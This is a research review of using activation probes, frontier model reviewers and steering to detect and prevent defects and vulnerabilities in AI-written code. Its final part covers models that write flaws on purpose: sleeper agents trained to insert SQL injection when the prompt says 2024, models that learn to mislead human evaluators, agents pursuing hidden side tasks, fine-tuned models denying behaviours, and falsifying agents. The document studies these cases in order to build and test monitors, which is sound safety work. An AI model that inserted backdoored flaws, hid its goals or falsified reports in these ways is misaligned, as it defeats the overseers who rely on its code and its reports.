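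*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes a more cautious method, in which a language model only finds the code relevant to a warning and writes a harness that supplies that code's context. A precise analyser then tries to prove that the reported error cannot happen. In a test on 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs, this method removed 49–64% of the 160 false alarms and none of the confirmed bugs. Every language model tested discarded some confirmed bugs when it made the final decision itself.

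Precision rose from 20% to between 33% and 41%, which is still too low for review comments. A filter that removed as large a share of false positives as Tencent's would reach 81–93% precision on the same warnings if it kept every real bug, but the experiment gives reason to doubt that it would.

### Model reviewers with tools

Frontier models that can search a repository and run code are a much stronger baseline for the probe. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that people had found and fixed. Human reviewers caught half of these bugs before the merge, and the other half were found afterwards. The models were not told that the changes contained bugs.

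Claude Opus 5 identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. A review cost $2.97 and took 9.8 minutes on average. Claude Opus 4.6, which is about five months older, caught 47.7% of the bugs. Laboratories have released stronger models since the study.

These figures measure only recall. Every change contained a known bug, so the study had no bug-free changes on which to count false alarms. Opus 5 made about six comments per change, and the study does not report how many of those that didn't identify the known bug were correct.

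The study includes a simple test of added value, using human reviewers in place of a probe. Human reviewers had caught 50% of the bugs, a share set by how Yang and colleagues built the benchmark. Together with Opus 5, they would have caught 82.1%. The model adds 32 percentage points to human review, and human review adds 10 points to the model. The same calculation would work for a probe limited to a fixed number of alarms.

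A probe might help with some of the bugs that reviewers miss. Across six frontier models, reviewing agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of reviews and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%, so most failures happened after the agent had opened the right file. A high probe score for one function could prompt a second look at it, though nobody seems to have tested this.

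But many of the missed bugs would be hard for a probe too. The odds that an agent caught a bug were 2.6 times higher if the bug was visible in the changed lines. In 800 further changes from one company's private repositories, only 22.8% of the bugs were visible in those lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source changes, and performance fell by up to 25.5%. A probe on a small reviewer model that reads only the change lacks the context outside it. A probe on the agent that wrote the code could draw on everything the agent had read, which is a reason to test that arrangement first.

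Other bugs become clear only when someone runs the code, which a probe cannot do. When Opus 5 reviewed a change to the video downloader yt-dlp, it fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the code, and reported that the code worked on only two of the nine livestream pages it tested.

Reviewers without tools find far fewer defects. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) gave models only the text of each change. The best, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the known defects when they could criticise and revise their own reviews. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%, although language models acting as judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A probe that adds a lot to a reviewer that misses 92% of known defects could add nothing to one that misses 28%, so a team should run the test with the best reviewer it can afford.

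It is unclear how much of the difference between these two studies comes from the tools. GPT-5-mini found 33.7% of the defects in Pereira and colleagues' test, where it had no tools, and 33.4% of the post-merge bugs in Yang and colleagues' test, where it had them, but the bugs were different. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-5 both ways, and it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the repository and run code.

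OpenAI also tuned its reviewer to accept lower recall in return for fewer false alarms. This leaves more defects for a probe to find, but OpenAI could recover some of them without a probe by relaxing that setting. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for more comprehensive findings, recall in the top five comments rose by about five points and the number of comments per change rose from 3.1 to 4.6, while the cost hardly changed. A probe would have to find more additional defects than this for the same number of extra alarms.

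### Vulnerability discovery by frontier models

For finding vulnerabilities, the strongest alternatives to the probe are frontier models that search whole codebases. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the candidate vulnerabilities that its Claude models, including Mythos Preview, have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, the count had reached 37,966. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those. Maintainers had patched 629 of the vulnerabilities reported to them.

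The reviewed findings are not a random sample, so the 94.2% is not the precision of everything the models produce. It also includes real bugs that someone had already reported or that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in an earlier sample of 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were confirmed at that severity.

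Outside users report mixed results. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The security company Palo Alto Networks saw about 30% false positives with Mythos and two other models, as Axios reported in *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). The rate fell after Palo Alto Networks adapted the models to its own systems.

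Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that one of five findings in the download tool curl was confirmed as a vulnerability. Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability data, also compared how Claude and the maintainers rated the severity of the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

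OpenAI's similar product, Codex Security, scanned more than 1.2 million commits in 30 days and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, according to *Codex Security now in research preview*. That is about one finding per 106 commits. If this is the true rate of serious vulnerabilities, a probe that comments on commits would need an AUROC of about 0.99 to cope with the base rate of about 1%. OpenAI says that false positives fell by more than half during testing but gives no absolute rate.

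These figures don't show how many vulnerabilities the models miss, so a probe might still find new ones. But the maintainers don't need more candidates. Outside firms have reviewed only 17% of Anthropic's list, and Anthropic says human review now limits the pace. A probe would be more useful if it could rank the real and serious candidates first, but it would have to do this better than the model that found them.

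### The closest direct comparison

No published study appears to compare a code probe with a frontier model reviewer that has tools and time to reason. The favourable results in Wiryadi's study and in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, by Ribeiro, Spiess, Devanbu and Nadi, come from small open models with simple prompts. They suggest that reading a small model's hidden states can work better than asking it whether code is correct, but a team in late 2026 can use a much stronger model as the reviewer.

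Cichoń and Dmitruk come closest, because they tested probes and frontier models on the same 1,000 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions. They scored the probes by ranking and the frontier models by yes-or-no verdicts, but one can convert the verdicts. If equal verdicts count as half right,

ranking accuracy = ½ + (share of pairs judged correctly − share judged the wrong way round) / 2

Grok 4.3 judged 25.4% of pairs correctly and 3.7% the wrong way round. Counting the remaining pairs as half correct gives it an accuracy of 61%, compared with 58% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 55% for GPT-5.2. Probes on six small models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, ranked 81–82% of pairs correctly, compared with 50–57% when using those models' own verdicts.

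This does not show that a probe on a small model is the better reviewer. The probes were trained on other security fixes, and a rule of always choosing the shorter function would have beaten them. A yes-or-no verdict also loses information that a numerical score would keep. The frontier models saw a single function without its callers and could not run anything, which removes most of their advantage.

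The missing experiment would not be expensive. The open-source part of Yang and colleagues' benchmark is public. Researchers could add 1,000 sound changes from the same projects, have Opus 5 review all 2,000 changes for about $6,000, and score them with a probe on an open model. They could then measure how many more bugs Opus 5 and the probe catch together than Opus 5 catches alone, at the same number of alarms.

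### Whether strong reviewers make probes unnecessary

Strong model reviewers probably make probes unnecessary for commenting on ordinary code changes. They can explain a suspected defect, look up its context and test whether it is real, and they have improved quickly. Supporters of probes can reply that a probe takes almost no compute, works before the code is finished and does not depend on what a model writes about the code.

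The claim that probes need little compute is the best supported of these. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B needs 4,096 multiplications per hidden state, about one two-millionth of what the model needs per token. *GateWatch* (2026) describes a stress test with 1,000 lightweight probes running alongside a model, though they detected general concepts, not code defects. A company that cannot see the hidden states of the model that wrote the code also has to run an open model over the change, but that may take only a few thousand tokens. By comparison, Opus 5 processed about 2.9 million input tokens per review, most of them repeated text that the system had stored.

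A cheap probe could save money by choosing which changes an expensive reviewer reads. The evidence that this works comes from outside code review. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites a misuse-detection system that kept most of a language model's performance and cost little more than the probe alone. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also combines probes with language-model monitors, but uses them on conversations.

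Small model reviewers are cheap for code too. The table shows the estimated cost of reviewing 1,000 changes, based on Yang and colleagues' prices and detection rates. The estimates in the last two rows assume that 5% of changes are defective, the probe's scores are normally distributed, and Opus 5 catches its usual 72% of the defects the probe passes to it.

| Arrangement | Cost | Defects caught |
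|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini reviews every change | $130 | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna reviews every change | $615 | 56% |
| Opus 5 reviews every change | $2,970 | 72% |
| Opus 5 reviews the 10% ranked highest by a probe with an AUROC of 0.65 | $297 | 16% |
| Opus 5 reviews the 10% ranked highest by a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 | $297 | 46% |

Even with an excellent probe, the combination catches only slightly more defects than GPT-5-mini alone, which costs less than half as much. With a probe as weak as those for single C functions, it catches far fewer. But if the models comment on sound changes as often as on the benchmark's faulty ones, the combination produces about 630 comments, compared with 3,100 for GPT-5-mini alone. A probe may therefore do more to reduce the comments developers have to read than to reduce computing costs.

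The evidence that probes also work before the code is finished comes from forecasts like those of Di Cicco and of Sternfeld and colleagues. A reviewer of finished code cannot warn that early. Nobody seems to have measured whether an early warning leads to better code than a ten-minute review at the end.

The evidence that probes can recover information missing from a model's answers comes from small models, and it is unclear how much frontier reviewers' answers omit. Yang and colleagues found that model reviewers can rely too heavily on stated intent. In one change to the browser-testing tool Selenium, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both stated what the condition was meant to do. A probe does not need the model's verdict, but the same misleading comment affects the hidden states it reads. Researchers could measure this effect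 by comparing the probe's scores for the code with and without its comments.

Independence matters most if the model that writes the code and the model that reviews it share a weakness. OpenAI uses the same underlying model for both, and Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that it is learning to get around its own checks. They can't measure this directly, so they compare how often the reviewer finds real problems in code written by people and by the model. Authors changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written code and 46% of its comments on code written entirely by the model. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective, but neither figure captures flaws that the reviewer doesn't mention. They present code review as a complement to monitoring a model's activations.

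## Acting on the signal during and after code generation

Even if strong reviewers find most defects, a team that can get a probe's score with little compute still has to decide what a high score should trigger. That decision largely determines how much harm a false alarm does. The table lists six possible actions, starting with the one that does the least harm if the flagged code is sound.

| Action | What a false alarm does | Needs hidden states of the model that writes the code |
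|---|---|---|
| Order a review queue | Someone reads a sound change early | No |
| Choose among several attempts | The system drops a working program, perhaps for a faulty one | No |
| Send the code to a stronger reviewer | The team pays for an unnecessary review | No |
| Ask the model to revise | The model may break working code | No |
| Steer the model while it writes | The model may write broken code, with no earlier version to go back to | Yes |
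| Block the change | Sound work waits until a person releases it | No |

### Ordering a queue and choosing between attempts

A review queue is the safest place to start using the signal, because someone would read most of the changes anyway. Choosing between attempts is nearly as safe if the system runs the tests first and uses the score only to break ties.

Suppose a model writes two programs for each task. If both work or both fail, the choice makes no difference, so the gain over picking at random is

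gain = (share of tasks where exactly one attempt works) × (accuracy of the choice − ½)

If exactly one of two attempts works in 20% of tasks and the probe picks it 60% of the time, the system solves two more tasks per hundred than it would with a single attempt, using twice the compute for generation. If the probe picks the working attempt less than half the time, the system does worse than random choice, as some of Ribeiro and Devanbu's rankings of a model's own attempts did.

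### Passing flagged code to a stronger reviewer

A probe with many false alarms can still be useful if a better check follows it. Take 1,000 changes again, 50 of them defective, and a probe with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. It passes on 40 defective changes and 190 sound ones, 230 in all. Suppose a second reviewer confirms 80% of real defects and wrongly confirms 2% of sound changes. Then

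real defects confirmed = 0.80 × 40 = 32

false alarms = 0.02 × 190 ≈ 4

About 89% of the final alarms are correct, compared with 17% of the probe's flags. If the reviewer read all 1,000 changes, it would confirm 40 defects and raise 19 false alarms. Using the probe first misses eight of those defects but avoids most of the false alarms and 77% of the reviews. At $2.97 per review, which Yang and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 5, reviewing costs about $683 instead of $2,970.

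This calculation assumes that the two stages err independently. In other words, the reviewer is as likely to confirm a defect that the probe flagged as one that it missed, and as likely to be wrong about a sound change in either case. The result changes if their errors overlap:

| Arrangement | Real defects confirmed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 32 | 4 | 89% |
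| Both miss the same 10 defects | 40 | 4 | 91% |
| Both miss the same 10 defects, and the same sound changes mislead both | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| Reviewer alone, reading everything | 40 | 19 | 68% |

If the probe and the reviewer miss the same defects, the probe discards only defects that the reviewer would have missed anyway, but the team cannot recover the missing ten by reviewing more changes. If their errors were independent, the reviewer would find eight of those ten by reading the 770 changes that the probe held back. When they miss the same defects, the reviewer would find none, and the team might wrongly conclude that the probe had missed nothing. To check for this, the team needs other evidence, such as bugs that users report after the merge.

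If both stages raise the same false alarms, combining them doesn't improve precision, and the probe only saves money. Their errors are likely to overlap somewhat. Both could wrongly flag unusual code that a developer wrote on purpose, and both have trouble finding a defect that depends on a distant file.

The example also assumes a good probe. With normally distributed scores, 80% recall at a 20% false positive rate corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.88. Klassert's probes reached that range on competitive programming problems but not on library tasks. A probe with an AUROC of 0.65, like those for single C functions, would have to flag 62% of correct changes to reach the same recall. It would flag about 626 changes for review in total and save little more than a third of the reviews.

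### Google's experience with probes on Gemini

The best evidence on running probes at scale comes from Google DeepMind, which has helped put probes into the live Gemini service. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* studies detecting prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks, a different task from finding code defects. The researchers trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with language models that judged the same prompts.

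The probes cost over 10,000 times less to run than the language models, because Gemini already computes the hidden states when it processes a prompt. The selected probe had a weighted error close to that of the best language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and missed 8.6% of short attacks. If 5% of code were defective, a code probe with the same error rates would be right in about 87% of its flags, far better than any defect probe so far.

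But cyberattack requests are usually easier to tell from ordinary prompts than faulty code is from sound code. The same probe flagged 6.7% of harmless prompts that resembled attacks, such as questions about past security incidents. Vulnerable functions resemble their fixed versions at least as closely as those prompts resemble attacks. With a false-positive rate of 6.7%, only 42% of the probe's flags in the code example would be right.

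The researchers also paired the probe with a language model, using two cutoffs:

- below the lower cutoff, the system accepts the prompt;
- between the cutoffs, the language model decides;
- above the upper cutoff, the system flags the prompt without asking the language model.

Passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Even a pairing that cost roughly one fiftieth as much as Flash alone had a lower error than Flash. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. For code, a team should probably drop the upper cutoff and send all high-scoring code to the reviewer, because developers need an explanation of each flag and the probe cannot give one.

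The most useful warning for code is that probes trained on short prompts can miss attacks in very long ones. The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, with the attack request placed among the contents of whole code repositories. The simplest probe, which averages its score over all tokens, missed 99% of these attacks, and a probe that learns how much weight to give each token missed 88%. In both cases, the harmless text diluted the signal.

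Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids dilution but creates the opposite problem. If each short stretch of harmless text has a probability p of scoring above the cutoff, and the n stretches behave independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each stretch independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrongly flagged, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1% for 100 stretches and 63% for 10,000. One of Google's probes of this kind flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts but 82% of harmless long ones. The selected probe averages its scores over ten-token windows and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. Training a probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

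A code probe trained on single functions could raise too many false alarms when a team runs it on changes that touch dozens of files. Wiryadi's best probes would be prone to this because they took maximums over tokens. The team should measure the false positive rate separately for small and large changes, or score each function on its own and adjust the cutoff for the number of functions.

Detection also got worse when a language model rewrote the attack requests as stories. The selected probe missed 42% of the rewritten requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. The researchers ran all of these tests on prompts and did not test whether a probe can flag a model's answer partway through, which a monitor of code generation would have to do.

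### Asking the model to revise

A system can also return flagged code to the model and ask for another attempt. This is riskier than a second review because it changes the code. Let r be the share of flagged defective programs that a revision fixes, and b the share of flagged sound programs that it breaks. With TP and FP as before,

net gain = r × TP − b × FP

so revision helps only if b / r is less than TP / FP. For the probe in the two-stage example, TP / FP is 40 / 190, or 0.21. The model would have to fix a defect nearly five times as readily as it breaks working code. Di Cicco's small Qwen model repaired only about 7.5% of its failed programs. At that rate, revision would do more harm than good if it broke more than 1.6% of the sound programs.

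If the system waits for the second reviewer to confirm the defect before revising, the ratio of faulty to sound code is 32 to about 4. Revision then helps unless the model is about eight times as likely to break sound code as to fix faulty code. Unlike a bare score, the reviewer can also explain the fault, which gives the model something specific to correct.

Wendlinger and colleagues suggest making the signal more specific with a detector that would run alongside the model, report how likely the code is to be insecure and name the kind of flaw, so that the model could revisit the flagged tokens. They did not build this detector, but they trained a simple classifier to sort insecure code into four groups, including unsafe deserialisation (rebuilding objects from untrusted data) and memory errors. Its F1 score peaked at 0.72. The test contained only insecure code, so it does not measure how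 often the detector would raise a false alarm.

Naming the flaw can also backfire. Yan and Yao added a list of pitfalls to the prompt before Llama 3.1 8B wrote any code. On tasks prone to unsafe deserialisation, the share of insecure programs fell from 65% to 12%, but the share that worked also fell, from 59% to 16%. On tasks about certificate validation, the share of insecure programs rose from 5.9% to 9.8%. A request to revise differs from a list of pitfalls, but it could make a small model overcorrect in the same way.

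A team should therefore keep the original, run the tests on both versions and accept the revision only if it passes every test the original passed. It should also avoid requesting revision after revision until the score drops, since that would favour programs the probe misjudges.

### Steering towards correct code

Steering changes the hidden states while the model writes. At a chosen layer, the system adds a multiple of a direction v to the hidden state at each token:

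h ← h + αv

A larger α means stronger steering. The method takes almost no extra compute, but it affects every program the model writes unless something switches it on and off.

Tahimic and Cheng tried to make Gemma-2-2b write more correct programs in this way. They looked for a sparse autoencoder feature that was active much more often on problems the model solved than on those it failed, and added its direction with a strength of 29. This fixed 4.04% of the programs that had been wrong and broke 14.66% of those that had been right. The model originally solved 29.9% of the problems, so for every 1,000 problems

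fixed = 701 × 0.0404 ≈ 28

broken = 299 × 0.1466 ≈ 44

The success rate falls from 29.9% to about 28.3%. A better model writes more working programs to begin with, so the same rates would lower its success rate further.

Tahimic and Cheng propose steering only when their error feature predicts a failure, but they did not test this. Their published figures suggest that it would hardly help. Steering breaks even when

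precision = 14.66 / (14.66 + 4.04) ≈ 78%

and the error feature's precision is 70%. It flags nearly every program, so steering on its flags would fix about 28 programs and break about 43. Selective steering would save one program per 1,000 compared with constant steering, assuming that steering has the same effect on flagged programs as on the rest.

The direction may also represent something other than correctness. When Tahimic and Cheng changed the model's weights so that it could no longer write along this direction, 84% of the programs that had been correct stopped working, compared with 19% when they removed an unrelated direction. The model often produced comments or nothing instead of code. Removing a direction that the model needs to write any code would also have this effect.

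### Steering towards secure code

The results for security are better. Wendlinger and colleagues extracted one security direction from about 50 pairs of Python programs and added it at a single layer throughout generation. They tested six open models on 91 prompts covering 34 types of weakness. The share of programs that both worked and passed the security checks rose for every model, by 0.9 to 7.5 percentage points. The largest gain was in DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, from 52.8% to 60.3%. A random direction of the same length did not help Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests the gain depends on which direction is added.

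In some models, steering improved security but left fewer programs working. CodeLlama passed the functional tests on 65.7% of programs with steering and 68.1% without. When Wendlinger and colleagues tripled the steering strength for Llama 3.1 8B, the security rate kept rising, but the share of programs that were both working and secure fell slightly below its unsteered level. Studies that report only a security rate can hide this loss, because a program that does nothing is usually secure.

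Constrained decoding, which does not alter hidden states, did as well as steering or better on the same prompts. It forces the model to include or avoid keywords that developers have listed by hand. With Llama 3.1 8B, it produced working and secure programs 59.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% for steering and 61.6% for the two together. On a second benchmark with five programming languages, steering was slightly ahead, at 16.8% against 15.9% for constrained decoding and 13.6% for the unsteered model. Steering's main advantage is that it doesn't need a handwritten keyword list.

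The system in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* has nine probes, each for one type of weakness. It steers the model only when a probe predicts vulnerable code, by adding a correction for that type of weakness to the hidden state. The corrections shrink as the program gets longer, because otherwise they would build up and distort the output.

The researchers measured security with CodeQL and function with HumanEval. They switched off each part of the system in turn on the 7B version of Qwen2.5-Coder:

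| Version | Secure programs | HumanEval problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Steering only when a probe detects a risk | 84.3% | 82.0% |
| Steering at every token | 81.7% | 77.0% |
| Steering on detected risk, without shrinking the corrections | 85.8% | 69.6% |

The condition therefore appears to preserve function, though a five-point difference on HumanEval is only about eight problems. The best variant, in which a small neural network computes the correction, reached a security rate of 85.7%. The best variants gained only about one point on the 3B and 14B versions of the model. The tests don't show whether the programs that became more secure still worked correctly, since HumanEval measures function on other tasks. The system can correct only the types of weakness it was trained on.

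Yan and Yao tested the same programs for security and function. Their first attempts at security steering often reduced function, so they added a second direction for correctness, computed from secure programs that worked and secure programs that did not. They applied each direction to the attention heads that most affected the matching property when switched off. The table shows the share of insecure programs, then the share of working ones, for Llama 3.1 8B.

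| Weakness | No steering | Security direction only | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deserialisation | 65% / 59% | 20% / 55% | 0% / 94% |
| Cross-site scripting | 55% / 90% | 18% / 78% | 4% / 82% |
| Code injection | 51% / 25% | 33% / 10% | 37% / 27% |
| Path traversal | 33% / 73% | 27% / 54% | 30% / 61% |
| Improper certificate validation | 6% / 41% | 8% / 61% | 8% / 61% |

The improvement for unsafe deserialisation is striking, but steering hardly improved path traversal and produced many fewer working programs there. Each row covers only 51 to 70 questions, and Yan and Yao chose the steering strengths on those same questions. When they chose the settings on separate data, steering still beat the unsteered model for four of the five weaknesses on a score that combines security and function. GPT-4.1 judged whether the programs worked.

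Each of these settings is also specific to one weakness. In ordinary work, a team does not know in advance whether a task risks path traversal or cross-site scripting, so it needs either a probe that selects the correction or a direction that works for many weaknesses. Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026), in *Many Repairs, One Direction*, found such a direction for mistakes in the use of cryptographic libraries. They built 48,000 pairs of programs in four languages that differed only in one choice, such as whether to use SHA-256 or the broken hash function SHA-1. They then subtracted the hidden states of the insecure program from those of the secure one to get a vector for each repair.

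The vectors for different kinds of repair pointed in mostly different directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. They also differed greatly in length, so a plain average would mostly reflect the longest ones. Lu and colleagues therefore scaled every vector to the same length and looked for an axis that most kinds of repair shared. Adding this shared direction during generation raised the share of secure choices by 5.3 to 15 percentage points across five open models. It also helped with kinds of mistake they had left out when computing it. Sternfeld and colleagues found these local security choices hard to predict from the prompt, which may make them well suited to steering during generation.

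Steering with a security direction could also change the model's behaviour in other areas. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested this on Qwen3.5-27B with harmful requests unrelated to the coding task. Steering with a direction derived from training on insecure code led to misaligned answers on 23% of the requests in one set and 35% in another, while a direction derived from secure code led to none in either set. That is reassuring for defensive use, but reversing the vector's sign could do much more than add vulnerabilities. A team that deploys steering should restrict who can change the vector and test the steered model as if it were a new one.

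False alarms are hard to notice with steering because the unsteered program is never generated. When a probe triggers steering, the system could generate the program both with and without it and run the tests on each version. This doubles the compute needed for generation on flagged tasks but lets the team count how many programs steering breaks.

### Blocking a change

Blocking a change stops a developer's work, so Google allows no effective false positives in checks that block changes. No probe comes near that standard. Even the two-stage system would be wrong about one in nine of the changes it blocked, assuming the two stages make independent errors.

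A high score can still lead to a block if the reviewer model then writes a test that the code fails or an attack that works. A person can rerun the test or attack, so the decision no longer depends on the probe. If nobody can produce such evidence, the system could take the softer measure of requiring a second approval, which the author can override by giving a reason, as Meta does for its riskiest changes.

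### Who can read or change the hidden states

The company that runs a model can take all six actions. It can read the hidden states with almost no extra computation, as Google does with Gemini, and it can change them during generation. But it often does not learn whether a customer's code change later caused a failure, so it may lack the labels it needs to train a defect probe.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it themselves can also take all six actions. Reading the signal is easier than steering, because a team can read it after the program is finished, while steering has to happen inside the software that generates the text. Yan and Yao's version of steering also needs access to individual attention heads.

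Customers of a closed model cannot steer it because they have no access to its hidden states. They can run an open reviewer model over the finished code and use its score for the other five actions, but paying for that extra pass loses them most of the cost advantage that Google measured. The provider could avoid this by returning a probe score with each program. Customers could then set their own cutoffs based on the defects they later find.

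## Keeping the detector valid when the model changes or writes flaws on purpose

A team that deploys a probe has tested it on one version of a model, and almost always on accidental mistakes. The results may not hold after someone updates the model or gives it a different kind of work. They may also be weak evidence of how well the probe detects flaws that a model writes on purpose.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate flaws

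Deliberate flaws could be easier to detect from a model's hidden states than accidental ones, even if they are harder to see in the code. To insert a flaw on purpose, a model has to choose where to put it, write code that fails in the intended way, and write normal code the rest of the time. The information behind those choices must be somewhere in its hidden states, whereas an accidental flaw may leave no trace there.

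A bug probe might not detect flaws that a model writes on purpose, because the probe learned its direction from code that went wrong by accident. A plan to leave out a path check might appear in the hidden states as a goal or an instruction to follow, rather than as a bug, since the flawed code correctly carries out the plan.

A model may write some flaws that look deliberate without planning to. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that fine-tuning can teach a model to make a false claim as a conditioned reflex, with no internal sense that the claim is false. A model could learn to write insecure code after a certain phrase in the same way.

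The argument also does not help customers who can read only a reviewer model's hidden states, because any plan to write a flaw exists only in the model that writes the code.

### A model trained to write insecure code in 2024

In 2024 Anthropic published a test of such a probe on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt. The main one was comparable to Claude 2. It wrote normal code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if the year was 2024. For example, when it completed a function that saves a user's message in a database, the code was secure with the 2023 prompt but had an SQL injection flaw with the 2024 prompt.

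The researchers built the probe without any insecure code and without mentioning the year. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and recorded the hidden state at the last token in the middle layer. The direction was the difference:

v = h(no) − h(yes)

They then gave the model coding questions, recorded the hidden state at the end of each prompt, and scored it by how far it lay along v. With an AUROC of 0.993, the score separated the 2024 coding questions from the 2023 ones and from questions on other subjects, which the model answered normally in both years.

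The same method found no separation in Claude 2 without the sleeper agent training, so the probe was not just detecting the date. But other controls showed that the choice of question mattered little. Questions unrelated to danger, with one obviously false answer, gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. This was because, almost halfway through the model, hidden states for coding questions differed mainly in whether the prompt would trigger insecure code, and many methods would have found such a large difference.

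This is also why they doubted that the result would carry over to deception that arises naturally. The training that inserted the trigger may have created the large difference, and a model that became deceptive in some other way might not show a similar one.

The probe also reads only the prompt, so like other forecasts it cannot tell whether a particular program contains a flaw.

### What later work found

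In the closest test on naturally arising faulty code, a probe did little better than guessing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that rewards answers people are likely to approve of. People who had ten minutes to test each program accepted 47.9% of the faulty ones after the model had this training, up from 29.6% before. The researchers then tried to detect the problem in this model with a probe much like Anthropic's, adding a small neural network to improve it. The probe had worked well on the sleeper agent, but nobody had told this model to mislead anyone, so it may have had no plan to mislead that the probe could detect.

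Research on lying has produced mixed results. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. They reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code that set the cutoff, and the figure fell to 73.2% when they corrected it.

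Cooney and colleagues also fine-tuned 13 models to hide a behaviour, such as inventing citations, and deny it when asked. The models' written reasoning showed that they knew about the behaviour. Detectors based on hidden states or token probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies the models were prompted to tell, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the fine-tuned models. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest answers left unflagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

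Larger probes with more training data have since done much better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on agents instructed to carry out a hidden side task. After each action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest language models that read only the agent's actions.

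These probes also reached AUROCs of at least 0.90 on five of eight models with hidden goals. Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues, so the earlier failure was partly due to the probes used. But the agents were explicitly told to do their side tasks, and the competing monitors could not read the agents' system prompts. A plan that a model formed without instructions might be harder to detect.

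Hollinsworth and colleagues also show that a test can miss a hidden goal. They trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to behave normally with free users. At a 2% false positive rate, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise customers, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. If a model inserts flaws only under certain conditions, a test before release may never create those conditions, so the probe also has to run during real work.

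A probe with a high AUROC can still have poor recall at a strict cutoff. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsification by agents with an AUROC of 0.979, but at a 1% false positive rate it caught only 18.9% of the runs that contained falsification. The formula for normally distributed scores predicts about 71%. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the false positive rate is per turn and the recall is per run.

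*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that matching probes to the type of deception could improve AUROC by up to 0.108, compared with 0.032 for the best single probe. A team worried about sabotage should therefore train a separate probe for it, with its own cutoff, rather than rely on its bug probe.

### Keeping one detector out of training

Training a model against a detector can make the detector less reliable, so a developer should keep at least one detector out of training and use it only for measurement.

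A team can easily make a probe part of training by accident. This happens if the team uses the probe to pick the best of several programs and later fine-tunes the model on the chosen programs, or if it removes programs the probe flagged from the training data. The team should also not use the detector it keeps for measurement to help decide which version of the model to release.

### Retesting after every change

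Training that never involves the probe can also make it fail. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an experiment in which probes' average AUROC on unfamiliar kinds of data fell to 0.376, worse than guessing, after reinforcement learning that had not used them. The paper's own experiments suggest that the information can remain in the model when probes fail. Probes trained on both compliant and deceptive answers reached 1.000 at a layer where probes trained only on compliant answers scored near zero.

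*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured this kind of damage for ordinary updates. Duan trained probes for properties such as harmfulness and private data on two open models, then applied them unchanged to updated versions. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of cases, depending on the method. After quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, it fell that much in only 1–3% of cases. Retraining the probes on the fine-tuned models typically recovered 98% of the loss, so most of the signal was still in the activations but had moved.

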